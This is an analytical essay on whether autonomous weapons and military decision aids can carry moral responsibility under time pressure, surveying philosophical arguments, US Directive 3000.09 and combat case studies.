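# Whether autonomous weapons and algorithmic decision aids can carry moral responsibility for military decisions made under time pressure

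## What a tactical decision requires, and where machines enter it

Armed forces use software in more and more of the decisions that lead to an attack. A decision aid analyses data and recommends targets or actions, but formally leaves the decision to a person. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Philosophers, lawyers and soldiers disagree about whether such systems can make the moral judgements an attack requires. They also disagree about who, if anyone, can fairly take the blame or credit when no person had time to judge.

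Suppose an officer commands the air defences of a base at the edge of a town. Radar picks up an object flying towards the base at 600 metres per second. It may be an enemy missile, or a friendly jet whose identification transponder has failed. Firing on a friendly jet will probably kill its crew, and holding fire against a missile will kill people in the barracks. Intercepting either one may scatter debris over the town.

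Some illustrative figures, which describe no particular weapon, give an idea of the time available. The radar first sees the object at 15 kilometres, so it arrives in 25 seconds. The tracking software needs 8 seconds to establish what the object is doing, and the interceptor must launch 10 seconds before impact. That leaves 7 seconds for a person, which begin with the object 10.2 kilometres away and end with it at 6. In general:

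time for a person = (detection distance ÷ speed) − tracking time − launch lead

The officer's share of the time depends heavily on the inputs. It falls to zero if the object is travelling at about 830 metres per second, and if two objects arrive together, the officer can give each only half the attention. An object at an airliner's speed, about 250 metres per second, would leave the officer 42 seconds, but only 2 seconds if hills hid it until it was 5 kilometres away.

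### The legal duties, and the judgement inside them

Three duties in the law of armed conflict bear on the officer's choice. They apply to defensive fire too, because Additional Protocol I of 1977, the main treaty on the subject, defines an attack as violence against the adversary "in offence or in defence". Distinction means directing attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions in attack require planners and commanders to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be protected or the harm excessive.

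Much of this is factual classification, such as whether the object is a missile or a jet, whether it answers an identification signal, where the debris would land, and how many people live there. A sensor or a model can get each of these right or wrong, and testers can count the errors. In the officer's case, speed alone answers the first question, since no airliner in service flies at 600 metres per second.

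Proportionality is mostly evaluation. No measurement establishes how many civilian deaths would be "excessive" for destroying a barracks, because civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit. Judging what is "feasible" also involves evaluation, since another check on the target takes time, and the delay may get one's own soldiers killed. Distinction is often pure classification for missiles and tanks, but it is harder with people. Someone has to interpret whether a wounded soldier who raises an arm is surrendering, or whether a civilian who drives a lorry of shells towards the front has lost legal protection.

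The officer also needs a threshold for how probable a threat must be before firing. Suppose the software gives a probability *p* that the object is a missile, *M* is the harm of letting a missile through, and *J* is the harm of destroying a friendly jet by mistake. If those were the only two things at stake, firing would do less expected harm whenever *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *J*, or equivalently, whenever *p* is greater than *J* ÷ (*J* + *M*). If the two losses are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. If a missile in a crowded barracks is nine times worse than a lost jet, the threshold falls to 10 per cent. Better sensors improve *p*, but somebody still has to set the ratio of *M* to *J*, whether the officer in the moment or an engineer and a commander months before. Where civilians may be the ones at risk, the law is also stricter than this calculation, because the protocol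 presumes, in case of doubt, that a person is a civilian.

### The decision cycle and the loop

Military writers often divide a decision into four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, devised this cycle (the "OODA loop") to explain air combat, and argued that the side that completes it faster gains the advantage. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* describes AI's role in each step. In the observe step, software filters and combines more radar, satellite and drone data than people could read. In the orient step, the data is interpreted, which for Boyd drew on a person's culture, experience and training as well as on analysis. Software helps here by finding correlations and assessing risks. In the decide step, simulations and wargaming tools compare courses of action. In the act step, unmanned aircraft, automatic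 defences and loitering munitions (which circle over an area until they find a target) can respond within milliseconds.

The officer observes during the 8 seconds of tracking, orients by working out whether the track is a missile or a jet, decides whether to fire or hold, and acts by launching.

Decision aids work in the first three steps. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates the first decision support systems to the 1970s, when designers built them by hand as decision trees. Newer ones learn patterns from data. One of the paper's examples is MetaConstellation, made by the US company Palantir, which merges feeds from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors and social media, and picks out objects such as vehicles. According to Palantir, it can also notify users when conditions they have set are met. Aids of this kind may also generate and rank options for a commander,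 and a ranking already contains some evaluation. If the officer's screen reads "probable missile, engage", the system has already applied a threshold like the one above.

Once activated, an autonomous weapon carries out all four steps by itself. Wood and colleagues treat it separately from decision aids because a criticism of one type of system does not always apply to another. The separation is useful for discussing responsibility, since the usual worry about a decision aid is that a person decides based on a machine's account of the facts, while the usual worry about an autonomous weapon is that nobody decides about the particular target.

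Three common shorthand terms describe the human role. A person *in the loop* must approve each attack before the system carries it out. With a person *on the loop*, the system attacks unless that supervisor stops it. When people are *out of the loop*, nobody can intervene once the weapon is active, either by design or because jamming has cut the link.

The officer has the same 7 seconds whether in the loop or on it, but the default is reversed. In the loop, the interceptor launches only if the officer approves by the fifteenth second. On the loop, it launches at the fifteenth second unless the officer has stopped it. An officer who freezes lets a missile through in the first arrangement and may shoot down a friendly jet in the second, so whoever chose the arrangement made part of the decision in advance.

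Weapons working out of the loop have already killed people. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten Ukrainian drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut in 2024, probably the first such deaths, and a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a gas station and, in Castellanos-Jankiewicz's words, "selected a target category, not a victim". The drone flew with no link to them, failed to clear a building and exploded near people sheltering there.

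Whether such a drone counts as autonomous depends on what "selecting a target" means, and states have not settled this. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) notes that no definition of a fully autonomous weapon is universally accepted. The most cited definition is in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. Under it, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if a supervisor can override it. A "semi-autonomous" weapon may find, track and home in on targets, so long as an operator has selected the individual target or a discrete group, such as one particular formation of tanks. Choosing a model of tank is not enough. If the Russian operators chose only a category of target, their drone is autonomous under the US definition.

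### What makes someone responsible

A person is morally responsible for an act when others can fairly ask that person to answer for it, and can blame or credit the person accordingly. Philosophers usually give three conditions:

- Capacity for moral agency: the one who acts can understand moral reasons and act on them. Nobody blames an infant or a landslide.
- Control: the one who acts could have done otherwise, or at least the act came from that agent's own choice and not from force.
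- Knowledge: the one who acts knew what they were doing, or could and should have found out.

The idea that moral responsibility requires control and knowledge goes back to Aristotle, who excused people for what they did under compulsion or in ignorance, unless the ignorance was their own fault.

The officer can plainly understand moral reasons, and has some control, with 7 seconds in which to press a button. But the officer sees only a symbol and a percentage, and has no time to find out how the software arrived at them. An autonomous air defence system controls the launch in a causal sense and may have better information than any person nearby, but most people doubt that it understands moral reasons or that blaming it would make sense.

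Legal liability is separate from moral responsibility. A state may owe compensation for a strike in which no individual did anything blameworthy, and a commander may deserve blame for carelessness but face no charge, because international criminal law generally requires intent and knowledge. Castellanos-Jankiewicz therefore thinks prosecutors are unlikely to be able to prosecute a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody can observe it. The law of armed conflict also treats each attack as the result of a single decision, which fits poorly with a swarm whose attacks arise from many machines interacting. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* says that a fallible commander can be convicted and punished, "but a fallible robot cannot". That is a good reason to ensure that a human can be prosecuted, but it does not show who was morally at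 fault.

Holding a duty is different from being to blame, because a duty is assigned in advance. Australian military doctrine, quoted by Hepworth and colleagues, lists responsibility, authority and accountability among the things a commander *has*, rather than does. A commander can hold the duty to prevent unlawful attacks, do everything it demands, and deserve no blame when one happens anyway. Official statements often fail to separate duty from blame. A US defence official told the news outlet NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that the operator and the commanders above, not the software, are responsible for using AI tools lawfully. This makes clear who holds the duty, but whether an operator is to blame for a particular death still depends on what that operator could control and know. If nobody meets the conditions for blame although somebody ought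 to answer for the death, philosophers call the result a responsibility gap.

### What US policy requires

The US Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The January 2023 version keeps the central requirement that designers build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary has no entry for human judgement or for what makes a level of it appropriate. The directive also does not specify how much time a person must have, how much they must understand, or whether the judgement must concern the individual target. Officials reviewing a new weapon look for human judgement in its "envisioned planning and employment processes", which suggests that a judgement made well before the engagement may count.

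A weapon must also complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or request further input. Trained operators must be able to understand its interface, see its status and switch its functions off. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive this requirement when there is an urgent military need.

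The U.S. Department of Defense exempts some weapons from that senior review, including operator-supervised systems that defend staffed installations by intercepting "time-critical or saturation attacks". This is very nearly the officer's situation. The exemption covers only the engagement of materiel (equipment), and the rules on testing and design still apply. Even so, US policy waives the senior review for weapons used in some of the engagements that leave a person the least time to judge. The practical case for this is that a missile is much easier to classify than a person, but that case is weaker if the object might be a crewed jet.

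The directive also does not require a human in the loop, although the official who spoke to NOTUS said it did. A participant in the 2023 revision, writing in War on the Rocks, called it a myth that the policy requires a human in the loop for tactical uses of force, and also a myth that it bans autonomous weapons. The directive covers only weapon systems, so it seems not to apply to a decision aid that only recommends targets and is not part of a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes to change this by treating the software chain that leads to a strike as a weapon system in its own right.

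Human Rights Watch (2023) called the 2023 text an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and accountability problems that autonomous weapons raise. Other governments use wording that is hardly more exact. An article in the Australian Army's journal The Cove compares the US phrase with Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". It also includes the call by 42 states in September 2025 for meaningful human control, which would require people to have enough understanding, time and power over a weapon to answer for what it does.

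In a national security memorandum of 5 June 2026, the US president gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive and called for a review every year after that. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary, asking what would protect US troops and allies if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or curtailed human judgement (Gallego, 2026). The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026) discussed it in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. As of early December no new version seems to have been made public, though the department may have completed one without releasing it. The Senate's defence bill would forbid the use of AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment" but, as NOTUS noted, it does not specify what that judgement would involve either.

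### The main positions

People who have thought about cases like the officer's hold roughly five views. Some believe that moral judgement cannot be fully written down as rules, and that only a human with a trained feel for the situation can see what it demands. Others accept that a machine might reach the correct answer, but think a decision to kill must also come from someone who understands the reasons for it. Defenders of automation reply that frightened and tired people decide badly when they have only seconds, and that a machine that makes fewer mistakes may, or even should, decide in their place. A fourth group objects to delegating the decision however well the machine performs, because no one can fairly be held responsible for the resulting deaths. The fifth view is that the commander who chose the weapon, its settings and where to use it can still be responsible for what it does,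 even if nobody had time to decide anything in the last 7 seconds.

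## The view that only a human can read the situation

Good soldiers notice things that no manual told them to look for. People who think that only a human can judge an attack start from there, and their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Moral judgement in combat depends on noticing what matters in the particular case.
2. Nobody can fully state what matters as rules that settle every case.
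3. Algorithms work only from written rules or from patterns learned from data.
4. So algorithms cannot exercise moral judgement in combat.

Philosophers call the second premise uncodifiability. The ability described in the first premise is situational judgement, a trained capacity to see what matters in a case without deriving it from a rule. The argument as stated rules out a machine that follows written rules. It has a gap, though, because it rules out a machine that has learned from examples only if learned patterns fail in the same cases as rules.

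### Practical wisdom and the trained eye

Aristotle held that practical wisdom (*phronesis*) is the ability to tell what to do in a particular situation. He distinguished it from good character, which is a matter of reliably feeling the right things and wanting to act well. Groff and Symons, in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, illustrate the difference with a comparison from the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse. A nice teenager wants to do right and usually does, but a wise adult also knows what to do when the case is unusual or when honesty and kindness conflict.

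In 1979 the philosopher John McDowell argued that however subtle a set of rules is, cases will turn up in which applying it mechanically strikes us as wrong. Suppose an engineer writes the rule "do not fire on a soldier with raised arms". A soldier may also raise his arms to wave comrades forward, so the engineer adds "unless others are advancing behind". But that exception removes protection from a soldier who surrenders while his unit advances behind him. The engineer can fix this too, but only if they already know what surrender looks like.

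Soldiers have their own names for this ability. Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who wrote *On War*, thought a commander needed *coup d'œil*, the ability to see at a glance a truth that most minds would miss or reach only after long study. German officers spoke of *Fingerspitzengefühl*, a feeling in the fingertips. Both terms describe a talent for winning, which a commander can have without caring who gets killed. Aristotle called this kind of skill cleverness, and counted it as wisdom only if it served good ends. Evidence of soldiers' good tactical intuition therefore does not show that they have good moral intuition.

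The best-known evidence on the tactical kind comes from the American psychologist Gary Klein. In the 1980s Klein and colleagues interviewed 26 experienced fire commanders about 156 decisions. In more than 80 per cent of the decisions, the commanders recognised the situation as a familiar type and took the action that went with it. The researchers had expected them to compare options. If there was time, the commanders first imagined carrying out the action, and changed it if they foresaw trouble.

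One of Klein's later cases closely resembles that of the officer with 7 seconds. In February 1991 Michael Riley, an air defence officer on the British destroyer HMS Gloucester, saw a radar contact off the coast of Kuwait. It could have been an Iraqi missile or an American jet returning from a raid, which looked alike on radar in size and speed. Riley felt almost at once that it was a missile. The ship shot it down, and it proved to be one. He believed that the contact had accelerated, but the recordings showed that it had not. Klein thinks the missile emerged from the radar clutter over land farther out to sea than the jets did, because it flew lower. On this account, Riley had watched many jets make the trip and noticed that this contact was different, but did not know what the difference was.

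Riley's case supports the first premise well. It supports the second less well, because Klein could later name the cue, which was the point at which a contact first appears, and that is a number software can use. Some of what experts cannot put into words is knowledge that nobody has analysed yet.

### What a machine might miss

In 2015, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser objected to autonomous weapons on the ground that moral judgement cannot be codified. They pointed out that this view is not confined to followers of Aristotle. Many philosophers who believe in general principles, including utilitarians, accept that applying a principle takes sensitivity and judgement. They left open whether such judgement requires consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust principles and intuitions against each other until they fit, but they thought a programmed computer could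 have none of these.

Purves and co-authors meant this objection to apply to every future machine. Unlike a complaint about poor sensors, it would still hold, if correct, however much the technology improved. Its breadth also makes it easier to challenge, since it depends on two contested claims, one about morality and one about what computers can ever do. They presented it as a strong reason against using autonomous weapons, but did not call for an absolute ban, and accepted that a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh it. They also objected that even a machine that always decided correctly would not be acting for moral reasons.

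James Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argues that machines cannot take over the "orient" step of Boyd's decision cycle because they lack the culture and experience it draws on. Machine learning predicts from past data, which works if the future resembles the past, but in war the enemy tries to prevent that. People faced with something new can look for the best explanation and question their own thinking.

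Johnson's example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 disbelieved a satellite warning of incoming American missiles. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the false alarm. Petrov later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He judged well under pressure, and no one had programmed the system to make that judgement. But once Petrov had given his reason, an engineer could have added it as a check. The example therefore supports only a weaker form of the defender's view, that a human has to be present the first time such a situation arises.

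Much of Johnson's case concerns strategy more than morality, such as when a state should de-escalate in a crisis. He accepts that automation generally helps when information is good and the required judgements are fairly predictable. He also expects automation to increase the demand for human judgement, because junior leaders will have to decide in real time whether to trust the software, and he doubts that training can prepare them for so much. If he is right about that, keeping people involved will not by itself ensure good decisions.

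Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, defend the same human ability but apply it to understanding systems whose workings neither users nor developers can follow. They suggest that a good operator can get to know such a system as a handler knows a dog, learning the signs that it is near its limits. They argue that human judgement must be uncodifiable, since otherwise someone could, and probably would, have coded it into the system already. This inference is weak because an ability that nobody has coded yet may still be codable, as with strong Go play, which engineers had not achieved in a program by 2010 but had by 2016.

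They also treat judgement as something a person can run out of. A commander who is tired, overloaded or upset has less of it, and a novice uses up more on each decision than a veteran. They advise keeping opaque systems switched off unless the commander expects to run out of judgement before the important decisions are over. A commander who has delegated something should then end the day with almost no judgement left, because any large remainder means that the delegation was unnecessary. The advice protects skills that would otherwise fade, but a commander who plans to finish near zero has nothing in reserve for a surprise. That commander also makes the last decisions of the day in the worst condition and is badly placed to notice it.

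### The naked soldier

Wood and Rebera illustrate what a targeting system would miss with an old example from military ethics, an enemy soldier who is taking a bath or lying in the sun. The law allows an attack because he has not surrendered and is not wounded, yet soldiers with such a man in their sights have often been unwilling to shoot. A system built to identify lawful targets would correctly classify him as one, with no grounds for holding fire. Wood and Rebera take no position on whether killing him would be wrong. They argue only that his bathing is relevant to that question, and that designers cannot train a system on every fact of this sort.

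One answer to the view that only a human can read the situation is that a weapon could be trained to detect a bathing soldier and programmed to hold fire. Defenders of the view will reply that the next soldier may be holding up his trousers as he runs, and the one after that may be feeding a dog. These men all look like ordinary people rather than soldiers, and no list of scenes captures that resemblance. The reply works well against a system that relies on a list, but less clearly against a learned model, which might recognise a new scene after seeing enough similar ones.

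Human soldiers can also read the same situation differently. The English writer Robert Graves, who served in the First World War, once saw a German soldier bathing behind the lines and disliked the idea of shooting a naked man. He handed his rifle to a sergeant, who shot the man. Graves and the sergeant saw the same scene and had the same army training. If practical wisdom means seeing what the situation calls for, at most one of them had it. An army that relies on situational judgement will have both kinds of soldier, and it can't easily tell in advance which kind will make a particular decision.

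### When every input agrees

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) argues for human judgement using a case in which his own failed. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. They were twenty hours into a firefight, had taken casualties and had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers watching through high-power scopes reported enemy movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one with a bullet and the other with a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

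Ramos concludes that, at least in close combat on the ground, software should inform decisions but never make them. A child crouching by the road in a war zone may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. He argues that people can judge which it is by inferring intent from context, while a computer only compares pixels with statistical patterns.

Ramos's own story gives some support to the opposing view. The people on that ridge had training, experience and a direct view, supposedly all that situational judgement needs, and they still got it wrong. Ramos grants that software might have changed the outcome by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions.

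Agreement between reports can mislead when the reports are not independent. Suppose that, before any reports come in, enemy and friendly troops are equally likely to be at a location, and that a report of "enemy" is four times as likely if the troops there are enemy as if they are friendly. Three independent reports raise the odds to 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, which is a probability of about 98 per cent. But if the snipers expected the enemy because of the intercepts, and the gunners because of the snipers, the three reports may be little better evidence than one. One report gives odds of 4 to 1, or 80 per cent, which leaves a one in five chance of firing on friendly troops. Ramos does not say whether the reports influenced each other, but tired people who share a radio net commonly influence each other.

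Software can track which reports depend on others if someone has designed it to. Given the same three reports and no warning that they were linked, it would have been as confident as the snipers and quicker to fire. The episode is good evidence for an aid that looks for contradictions, but poor evidence that a person's judgment of the situation is reliable after twenty hours of fighting or that a machine should have made the decision.

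### Learning without rules

Critics object most strongly to the third premise, which groups written rules with learned patterns. Engineers give a neural network many examples with the answers attached, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its answers match. Nobody writes out the rules it follows. The trained network can cover cases that no one could have listed, much as people recognise a friend's walk without being able to describe it.

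*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, 2021) tested Delphi, a network trained on people's moral judgements, on everyday ethics. Delphi rated helping a friend as good and helping a friend spread fake news as bad. It coped well with new situations, while off-the-shelf networks without this training judged poorly. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) objected that morality is too open-ended to learn in this way, and that an average of people's judgements is not correct just because it is the average. Even so, Delphi told the two kinds of help apart, and so handled an exception without being given a rule for it.

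The fact that moral judgement cannot be reduced to rules therefore does not by itself rule out learned systems, and it may even be a reason to prefer them. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) argues that learned, implicit specifications represent moral behaviour better than hard rules do. *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator* (2023) adds that a model can train on a wider range of social circumstances than any one person encounters.

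*In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* applies the idea to weapons. It accepts that no rule covers every contingency, and proposes adding a network to a rule-based weapon so that the machine acquires moral habits, roughly as children do. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, who designed a rule-based controller of this kind, objects that operators could not reliably predict such a machine and that it could not reconstruct a justification for its choices. The article replies that people are unpredictable too, and that their justifications are mostly rationalisations after the fact. Riley's case supports this, since he sincerely gave a false explanation for a correct decision. But investigators can question an officer and catch the error, as Klein did. A network's bad habit would also be present in every copy of it, rather than confined to one officer.

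Groff and Symons set out the defenders' more careful reply. They grant, for the sake of argument, that training could give a machine good habits and bring it up to the level of the nice teenager. But they argue that it would still be unable to decide which of two good principles should give way. Suppose designers train a weapon on one set of examples about protecting its own side's soldiers and another about sparing civilians. When these aims conflict, the weapon needs a way to rank them. A third set of examples could teach it a ranking, but it would then need a way to determine when that ranking applies, and so on without end.

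The same regress seems to threaten people, who also learned to weigh principles from upbringing and experience, without a separate teacher for every ranking. Groff and Symons answer that practical wisdom is a power that does not reduce to any regular link between situations and responses. Readers who do not already share Aristotle's view of such powers have little reason to accept this, and Groff and Symons concede that their argument will not settle much for a Kantian or a utilitarian. Their example of Sparrow, a 2022 chatbot that could not decide between its rules when they conflicted, is also dated. Newer systems have faults too. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites findings that language models can fail to notice when a situation violates human values and can judge inconsistently from case to case. These faults are good reasons not to trust a particular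 system, but they do not rule out a learned system that does better.

Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, thinks that this argument would also count against driverless cars, which most philosophers welcome and which now carry passengers in several cities. Human judgement seems indispensable in city traffic too, because it is full of unwritten rules and surprises. A driver has to read a police officer's hand signals, allow for other people's bad driving, and decide whether going slightly over the limit is reasonable. The comparison undermines any claim that machines can't cope with unwritten rules. It is less persuasive about war, because fighters often disguise themselves as civilians, while other drivers rarely try to deceive the car. Dombrovszki plays this down on the ground that everyone wants combatants and civilians to be easy to tell apart,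 but a guerrilla who survives by blending in wants the opposite.

### How people come to see what matters

There is also reason to doubt the second premise as an account of people. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) reports that research in moral psychology has found that rules drive human moral judgement at least in part, although people agree that it is sometimes right to break them. The paper proposes that people often follow rules by fast thinking, and that slow, deliberate thinking can work out when to override them. Followers of Aristotle hold nearly the opposite view, that a wise person sees the exception at a glance. If the proposal is right, an officer with 7 seconds to decide will mostly apply rules and show little of the flexibility that is supposed to set people apart. However, the proposal concerns everyday settings and is not a finding about trained officers.

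Following a rule can be demanding. Schieman, who teaches at the US Military Academy, argues in *LAWS and the Law* that a machine would need to handle very different kinds of rules, words whose meaning varies, and reasoning that takes in the whole situation. A defender of the human-only view can therefore drop the claim that no set of rules can capture morality, and argue only that the existing laws of war require more judgement than machines have. That claim is easier to defend, but it may not hold for long because it depends on how good the machines are.

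Human intuition also comes from examples, and it is only as reliable as what the person learned from them. In 2009 Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for documenting how intuition goes wrong, wrote a paper on when to trust an expert's intuition. They agreed that it can be trusted only if the surroundings contain regularities that a person can learn, and the expert has had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. They also agreed that feeling sure is not a reliable sign of being right.

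Fire commanders meet both conditions fairly well, since they soon see whether the fire goes out. An air defence officer can meet them in a simulator, which shows within seconds whether the target was a missile or a jet. A neural network can learn from the same recordings.

Proportionality is much harder to learn in this way. A commander who orders a strike on a building may never find out how many people were inside, and even an exact count would not show whether the number was excessive. So neither the commander nor the network can practise against known correct answers. People can still be corrected through criticism, argument and remorse, and a machine may have nothing like these. Wood and Rebera, following Aristotle, describe moral training as learning to take pleasure in good actions and to feel ashamed of disgraceful ones. But these forms of correction pass on whatever standards the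 unit has, so a unit that feels no shame about dead civilians will teach its recruits to feel none.

Heller (2023) objects that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an imaginary soldier who perceives the world accurately and reasons well. Arkin similarly points out that human soldiers sometimes break the laws of war. Schieman replies that, with rare exceptions, soldiers who break these laws were able to follow them. This is a fair point and matters for whether those soldiers deserve blame, but civilians' safety depends on what soldiers actually do.

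### Seven seconds at a screen

Several defenders limit the view to situations where a person has something to read. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in structured airspace. Wood and Rebera would let an overloaded commander hand over to a machine the whole process of finding and attacking incoming missiles and drones. The officer at the base has a symbol and a percentage to go on, and can see nobody who might be surrendering or taking a bath. Riley could use his trained eye because he had watched the unprocessed radar picture day after day. A screen that shows "probable missile, engage" leaves out the detail in which he noticed something odd, so a decision aid can leave the officer in charge but remove the information the officer would have used to judge.

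One response is to have people exercise their judgement earlier, when they decide whether to switch the system on and what it may attack. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) finds growing agreement that judgement before deployment can count, although policymakers and scholars still disagree about what human judgement consists of. This response is difficult to reconcile with the view that only a human can read the situation. That view starts from the claim that rules cannot cover every case, and an officer who decides on Monday which kinds of contact the system may attack on Tuesday is writing a rule. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) warns against treating legal compliance as a substitute for judgement, and a similar complaint could be made about a setting chosen in advance. Wood and Rebera propose keeping the permission to attack narrow in time and place so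 that fewer unforeseen cases can arise while it is in force, which works better over an empty sea than over the edge of a town.

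## The view that a correct decision is not enough

Suppose the air defence software at the officer's base never mistook a jet for a missile, and always weighed the danger to the town as a wise commander would. Critics could no longer object that machines cannot read a situation, but some philosophers and lawyers would still object to letting the system kill, because they think it matters who or what decides on a death, and why. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, call such objections deontological. They apply even to an autonomous weapon that achieves a just aim with the fewest possible casualties on every side.

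### Killing for the right reasons

The blog Philosophical Disquisitions imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who picks a wrong target 20 per cent of the time, and a machine with no moral judgement that does so 5 per cent of the time. Most people would choose the machine. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's second objection of 2015 tries to say what would still be wrong with that choice:

1. Anyone who decides matters of life and death must act for the right reasons.
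2. Acting for a reason takes mental states such as beliefs and desires, or at least the ability to treat a fact as a reason.
3. An autonomous weapon has none of these.
4. So an autonomous weapon cannot kill for the right reasons, even if it kills exactly the people a good soldier would have killed.

The first premise comes from just war theory, which has long required a state to have the right intention when it goes to war. Purves and co-authors extend the requirement to each soldier's acts during the fighting. Dombrovszki objects that the traditional theory does not go that far, although Augustine and Aquinas did care about the spirit in which a soldier kills.

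Two imaginary soldiers are meant to make the premise convincing. One is a racist who joins an army fighting a just war of defence because he hates the invaders' ethnic group. He kills only lawful targets, but out of hatred. The other is a sociopath who takes no pleasure in harming people but never sees harm as a reason not to act. He likes following orders, and he obeys the rules on distinction and proportionality. If sending either man to war is troubling even though he kills the right people, then reasons matter as well as results. An autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath. Purves and co-authors accept that every army fails to screen out some sociopaths, but they think deploying large numbers of them as a policy would be worse, and buying autonomous weapons is also a matter of policy.

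These cases are an imperfect test of whether a correct decision is enough. Many people would distrust both soldiers because they expect them to break the rules once nobody is watching. The stories rule this out, but readers may still feel uneasy for that reason. A weapon may also misbehave when nobody is watching, but that would be a performance fault, which this objection is supposed to set aside.

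Skerker and colleagues, two of whom helped write the original objection, now concede that it "cuts both ways", since a machine that cannot act for good reasons cannot act for bad ones either. Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, concludes that the machine is preferable to ordinary troops, who will probably act for the right reasons but may not. Only ideal troops would be better in this respect, and the machine might be preferable even to them if it saved more lives. Young's preference depends on how much worse a bad reason is than no reason. Suppose nine soldiers in ten fire for the right reasons and the tenth fires out of hatred. Replacing all ten with machines removes nine good motives along with the bad one. That is an improvement in motives only if the hatred is more than nine times as bad as each good motive is good, and nobody has a scale for measuring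 this.

Another reply is that the reasons that matter are those of the person who deploys the weapon. Dombrovszki thinks it is enough for commanders to give their orders with the right intention. Burri, quoted in *A case for “killer robots”*, similarly requires only that a conscientious commander use the weapon where it can detect the conditions that make killing permissible.

An example that Purves and co-authors borrowed to show that intentions matter also supports this reply. Giving Mary flowers is generous if the aim is to cheer her up and spiteful if it is to make her boyfriend jealous. If a courier delivers them, only the sender's reasons matter. But an autonomous weapon is more like a courier told to give the flowers to anyone who looks sad. The sender is still generous, but has never thought about Mary. Whether that is a defect in a missile strike depends on whether killing someone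 requires a reason that concerns that particular person.

Robillard, in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, rejects the objection altogether. As Skerker and colleagues summarise his view, the weapon makes no decisions of its own and only carries out conditional orders that its designers wrote. They reply that soldiers have no moral relationship of this kind with designers. If they did, an enemy could justifiably kill a retired engineer because of an aircraft he helped design 30 years before. Their reply counts against attributing the decision to the designers, but it does not address the commander's reasons.

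### Whom soldiers permit to kill them

Skerker and colleagues try to repair the objection by asking why soldiers may kill each other at all. Everyone normally has a right not to be attacked. On their account, people who enlist give up this right towards enemy soldiers who obey the rules of war, and gain a matching permission to attack them. Soldiers accept this exchange implicitly by taking on the role.

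A soldier can give this permission only to someone who can hold duties in return. That person must understand what a life is worth to the one living it, which people learn from caring about their own projects and knowing that they will die. A machine has no such experience, even if it imitates a person well. So no soldier has given a machine permission to attack, and the officer who launches it cannot transfer their own permission to it. Skerker and colleagues compare the officer to a tax accountant, whose permission to read a client's papers does not include permission to send them to another firm.

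This version requires only that soldiers be able to act for moral reasons, so a soldier who fires in anger is not a counterexample. It also permits long-range weapons, because a submarine officer who launches a missile chooses the target and can understand what the launch will do, even though the victims are out of sight.

The argument rests on the contested doctrine that soldiers on both sides of a war have an equal right to kill. Skerker and colleagues offer the argument mainly to explain why people find these weapons repellent, and one of the three does not feel that being killed by a robot is worse than being killed by a terrorist. It is also unclear why soldiers would insist on a human attacker. They are supposed to accept the rules of war partly because the rules benefit both sides, and a weapon that recognised surrender more reliably than a frightened conscript would benefit them too.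 Skerker and colleagues grant this benefit but reply that a machine without permission to attack has no legitimate targets. A soldier deciding which rules to accept has no reason to find this reply persuasive.

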